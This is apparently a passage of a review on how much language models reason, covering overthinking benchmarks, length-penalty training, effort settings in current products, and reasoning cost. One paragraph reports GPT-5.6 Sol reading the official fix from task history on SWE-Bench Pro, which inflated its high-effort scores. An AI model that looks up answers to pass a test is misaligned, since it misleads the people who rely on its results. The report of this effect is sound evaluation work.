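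Training for too long with a length penalty can also reduce accuracy. In Wan and colleagues' training run, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 94.5% at step 20 and dropped sharply soon after step 60, so they stopped at step 60. They chose this stopping point using the same test set they report results on, which makes those results somewhat optimistic.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

A method that shortens all reasoning will look good on easy questions, so a fair test also needs questions that require reasoning. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines results on both kinds of question in a single score.

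The easy part has 1,327 questions that a language model wrote on 72 subjects, such as how many centimeters long a one-meter steel rod is. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a question only if Llama 4 Maverick, a model without a thinking mode, gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. They added 133 mathematics problems from the two lowest levels of MATH. For the hard part, they chose tasks on which a small model with thinking beat a far larger one without it by more than 10 points. The hard part has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition problems.

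On the easy part, a correct answer that uses t thinking tokens scores 1 − t/1,000, or zero if t is above 1,000. A wrong answer scores zero. The benchmark then combines the average easy score A with the accuracy B on the hard part:

F = 2AB / (A + B)

This average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. GPT-4o scores 95.3 on the easy part and 9.8 on the hard part, so its average is 17.8.

| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: score | Hard: accuracy | Combined |
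|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score of the 33 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The score depends heavily on the 1,000-token cutoff and doesn't count reasoning a model writes in its visible answer.

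The accuracy column is more relevant to the claim that reasoning hurts on easy questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-8B were both about 2 points more accurate with thinking on, and Qwen3-1.7B gained almost 5. Thinking turned some right answers into wrong ones, but it corrected a larger number of wrong answers. A different model selected the questions, so this comparison avoids the selection error that comes from sorting problems by a model's own attempts.

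Aggarwal and colleagues then tested six combinations of a model and a method for reducing overthinking. All six used fewer tokens on the easy part, but five lost accuracy on the hard part. The worst case was L1, which trains a model to keep to a requested length. It cut Qwen3-8B's thinking on easy questions by 45% and its accuracy on hard ones from 47.7% to 34.6%.

AdaptThink changes the reward in reinforcement learning to favor shorter responses. Applied to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut thinking on easy questions by 82% and raised accuracy on hard ones from 23.6% to 25.4%. Outside mathematics, the reduction was only about 37%, which suggests that the model had partly learned which mathematics problems were easy.

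A router that chose between Qwen3's two modes scored 46.9, compared with about 24 for either mode alone and 61.2 for an oracle. Telling the models not to overthink cut their thinking on easy questions by 23% without reducing accuracy on them, but lowered scores on the hard questions by 1.1 points.

The length of the models' reasoning often depended on superficial features of the question. Reasoning was longer when the answer was a number, even for simple facts, and each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened it by about 42 tokens.

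### Reasoning inside agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, over several steps. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) built an agent in which a small model decided whether to use tools and one of three models wrote the final answer. They tested it on MATH-500 and on GAIA, whose questions often require outside information. GPT-4.1 judged whether each run used too much reasoning, too little or about the right amount.

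| Final model | MATH-500: accuracy | Too much | Too little | GAIA: accuracy | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 92.4% | 89.4% | 4.8% | 11.5% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6% | 68.0% | 8.0% | 12.1% | 38.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 19.8% | 22.0% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 71.5% |

On both MATH-500 and GAIA, Phi-4-reasoning took about 180 seconds per final answer, compared with about 70 for Qwen3.5-4B. It was 4.8 points more accurate on MATH-500 but slightly less accurate on GAIA.

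The GAIA labels are hard to interpret because Mia and Amini limited answers to 4,096 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning reached that limit on 164 of 165 questions, and 130 of its answers were incomplete. The judge may often have labelled long reasoning as too little reasoning because the limit cut it off. On MATH-500, the same model reached the limit on 482 of 500 problems but still got 92% of those right, so it had usually stated the answer well before the limit.

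### Settings in current products

Most developers now let users set an effort level and leave the model some freedom over how much to reason within it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think. At low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks, at medium it may skip thinking on simple queries, and at high it thinks on most requests that benefit. The highest level, max, puts no limit on the length of thinking. The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high for most other models. In the Claude app, Anthropic recommends low or medium effort for routine tasks.

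OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accept effort levels from "none" to "max", according to Docker's developer guide *Thinking / Reasoning*. Moon (2026) confirmed in *The Price of Thinking* that these models default to medium effort. Google offers thinking levels for Gemini. OpenAI also tried routing in ChatGPT. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the request.

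Developers of open-weight models have disagreed about whether one model should have both a reasoning and a non-reasoning mode. Alibaba combined them in Qwen3 in April 2025, then returned to separate models that July, saying that training them separately gave better quality. DeepSeek combined its chat and reasoning models a month later in V3.1.

The same label can refer to quite different controls. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, summarize how several developers produce them:

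- OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions.
- Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning.
- DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and combined them in DeepSeek-V4.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 learned from penalties for exceeding a token budget set for each problem.
- Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model a numerical effort value during training and charged it for every token.

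Most of these training methods teach a model how much to write. As Sun and colleagues point out, none of them guarantees that the model will do better on a particular question at a higher setting.

### Higher effort on easy questions

No public test appears to have measured a late-2026 model's accuracy at each effort setting on ordinary questions chosen in advance as easy. The closest evidence suggests that higher effort mostly adds cost on such questions.

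Sun and colleagues ran eight models from mid-2026 at several settings. They gave each model ten attempts at each AIME 2026 problem and four at each GPQA-Diamond question. Average accuracy generally rose with effort:

| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA-Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
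| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME 2026 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA-Diamond | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did worse at low effort than with thinking off, but this may not mean that a little reasoning hurt its performance. Sun and colleagues set an effort level only when thinking was on. With thinking off, the model may have used its default of high effort and worked through the problems at length in its visible answers.

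Easy tasks were those a model solved at every effort level, so the comparison measures only cost. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Models also failed at higher effort on some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. Each task had only one run per setting, so luck could produce many such reversals. Sun and colleagues checked a similar benchmark with four runs per task and found reversals at rates comparable to chance.

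*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a test on simple questions. It tested GPT-5.4 on questions about what was in front of or behind what. Accuracy rose by 20.6 points from no reasoning to low effort, reaching 97.7%, and then rose to 99.4% at medium and 99.9% at high. The rule for answering is simple, but some of the questions were very long, so not all of them could be solved in a few steps.

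The clearest recent drop in accuracy from extra reasoning came on hard questions. *CaveBench* (2026) used 200 six-step questions about physical experiments shown in images. Going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. One possible explanation in the paper is that with more effort, a model attends to more details of the image and may then misread them. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs, though neither result concerns easy questions.

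### Paying for effort

When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent on software tasks that it solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. This was partly because it made 28.4 model calls per task instead of 14.7, and the user pays for each call to process the growing history again. For the same reason, turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

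Some of the apparent benefit of high effort on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, came from looking up the answer. The task files included a history that could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. With the history in place, it solved 61.4% of tasks at low effort and 77.3% at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% at both settings. The test had only 44 tasks, but it shows how a benchmark can overstate the benefit of extra reasoning.

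List prices are also a poor guide to what reasoning will cost. A model priced at $2 per million tokens that writes 10,000 tokens costs 2 cents per answer, while one priced at $10 that writes 1,000 costs 1 cent. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) found that the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. According to Moon's summary, the number of thinking tokens was the main cause of these reversals on single-turn tasks, and the cost of repeating the same question also varied a lot.

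Moon's own experiment ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 AIME problems, with five calls each, and compared requesting high effort with leaving the effort level unspecified. The default is also high, so the two settings should have been equivalent. The explicit request still cost about 15% more per call, with no detectable difference in accuracy. The result reveals little about the effects of higher effort, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting modest cost differences between settings.

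Sun and colleagues tested two ways to choose effort for each task. Models asked to pick a level from the task description did not consistently beat random choice. Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failed check worked better. It matched or beat always using the highest effort on every benchmark, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA-Diamond.

This retry policy allows a second attempt, which constant top effort does not. On a set of long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8% with a low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort one, at $3.80 per task. Two high-effort attempts solved 79.9% at $6.04, and two low-effort attempts solved 59.6% at $1.69. The policy also needs a reliable way to tell when an answer is wrong. Programmers often have tests for this, but people asking ordinary questions usually have no such check.
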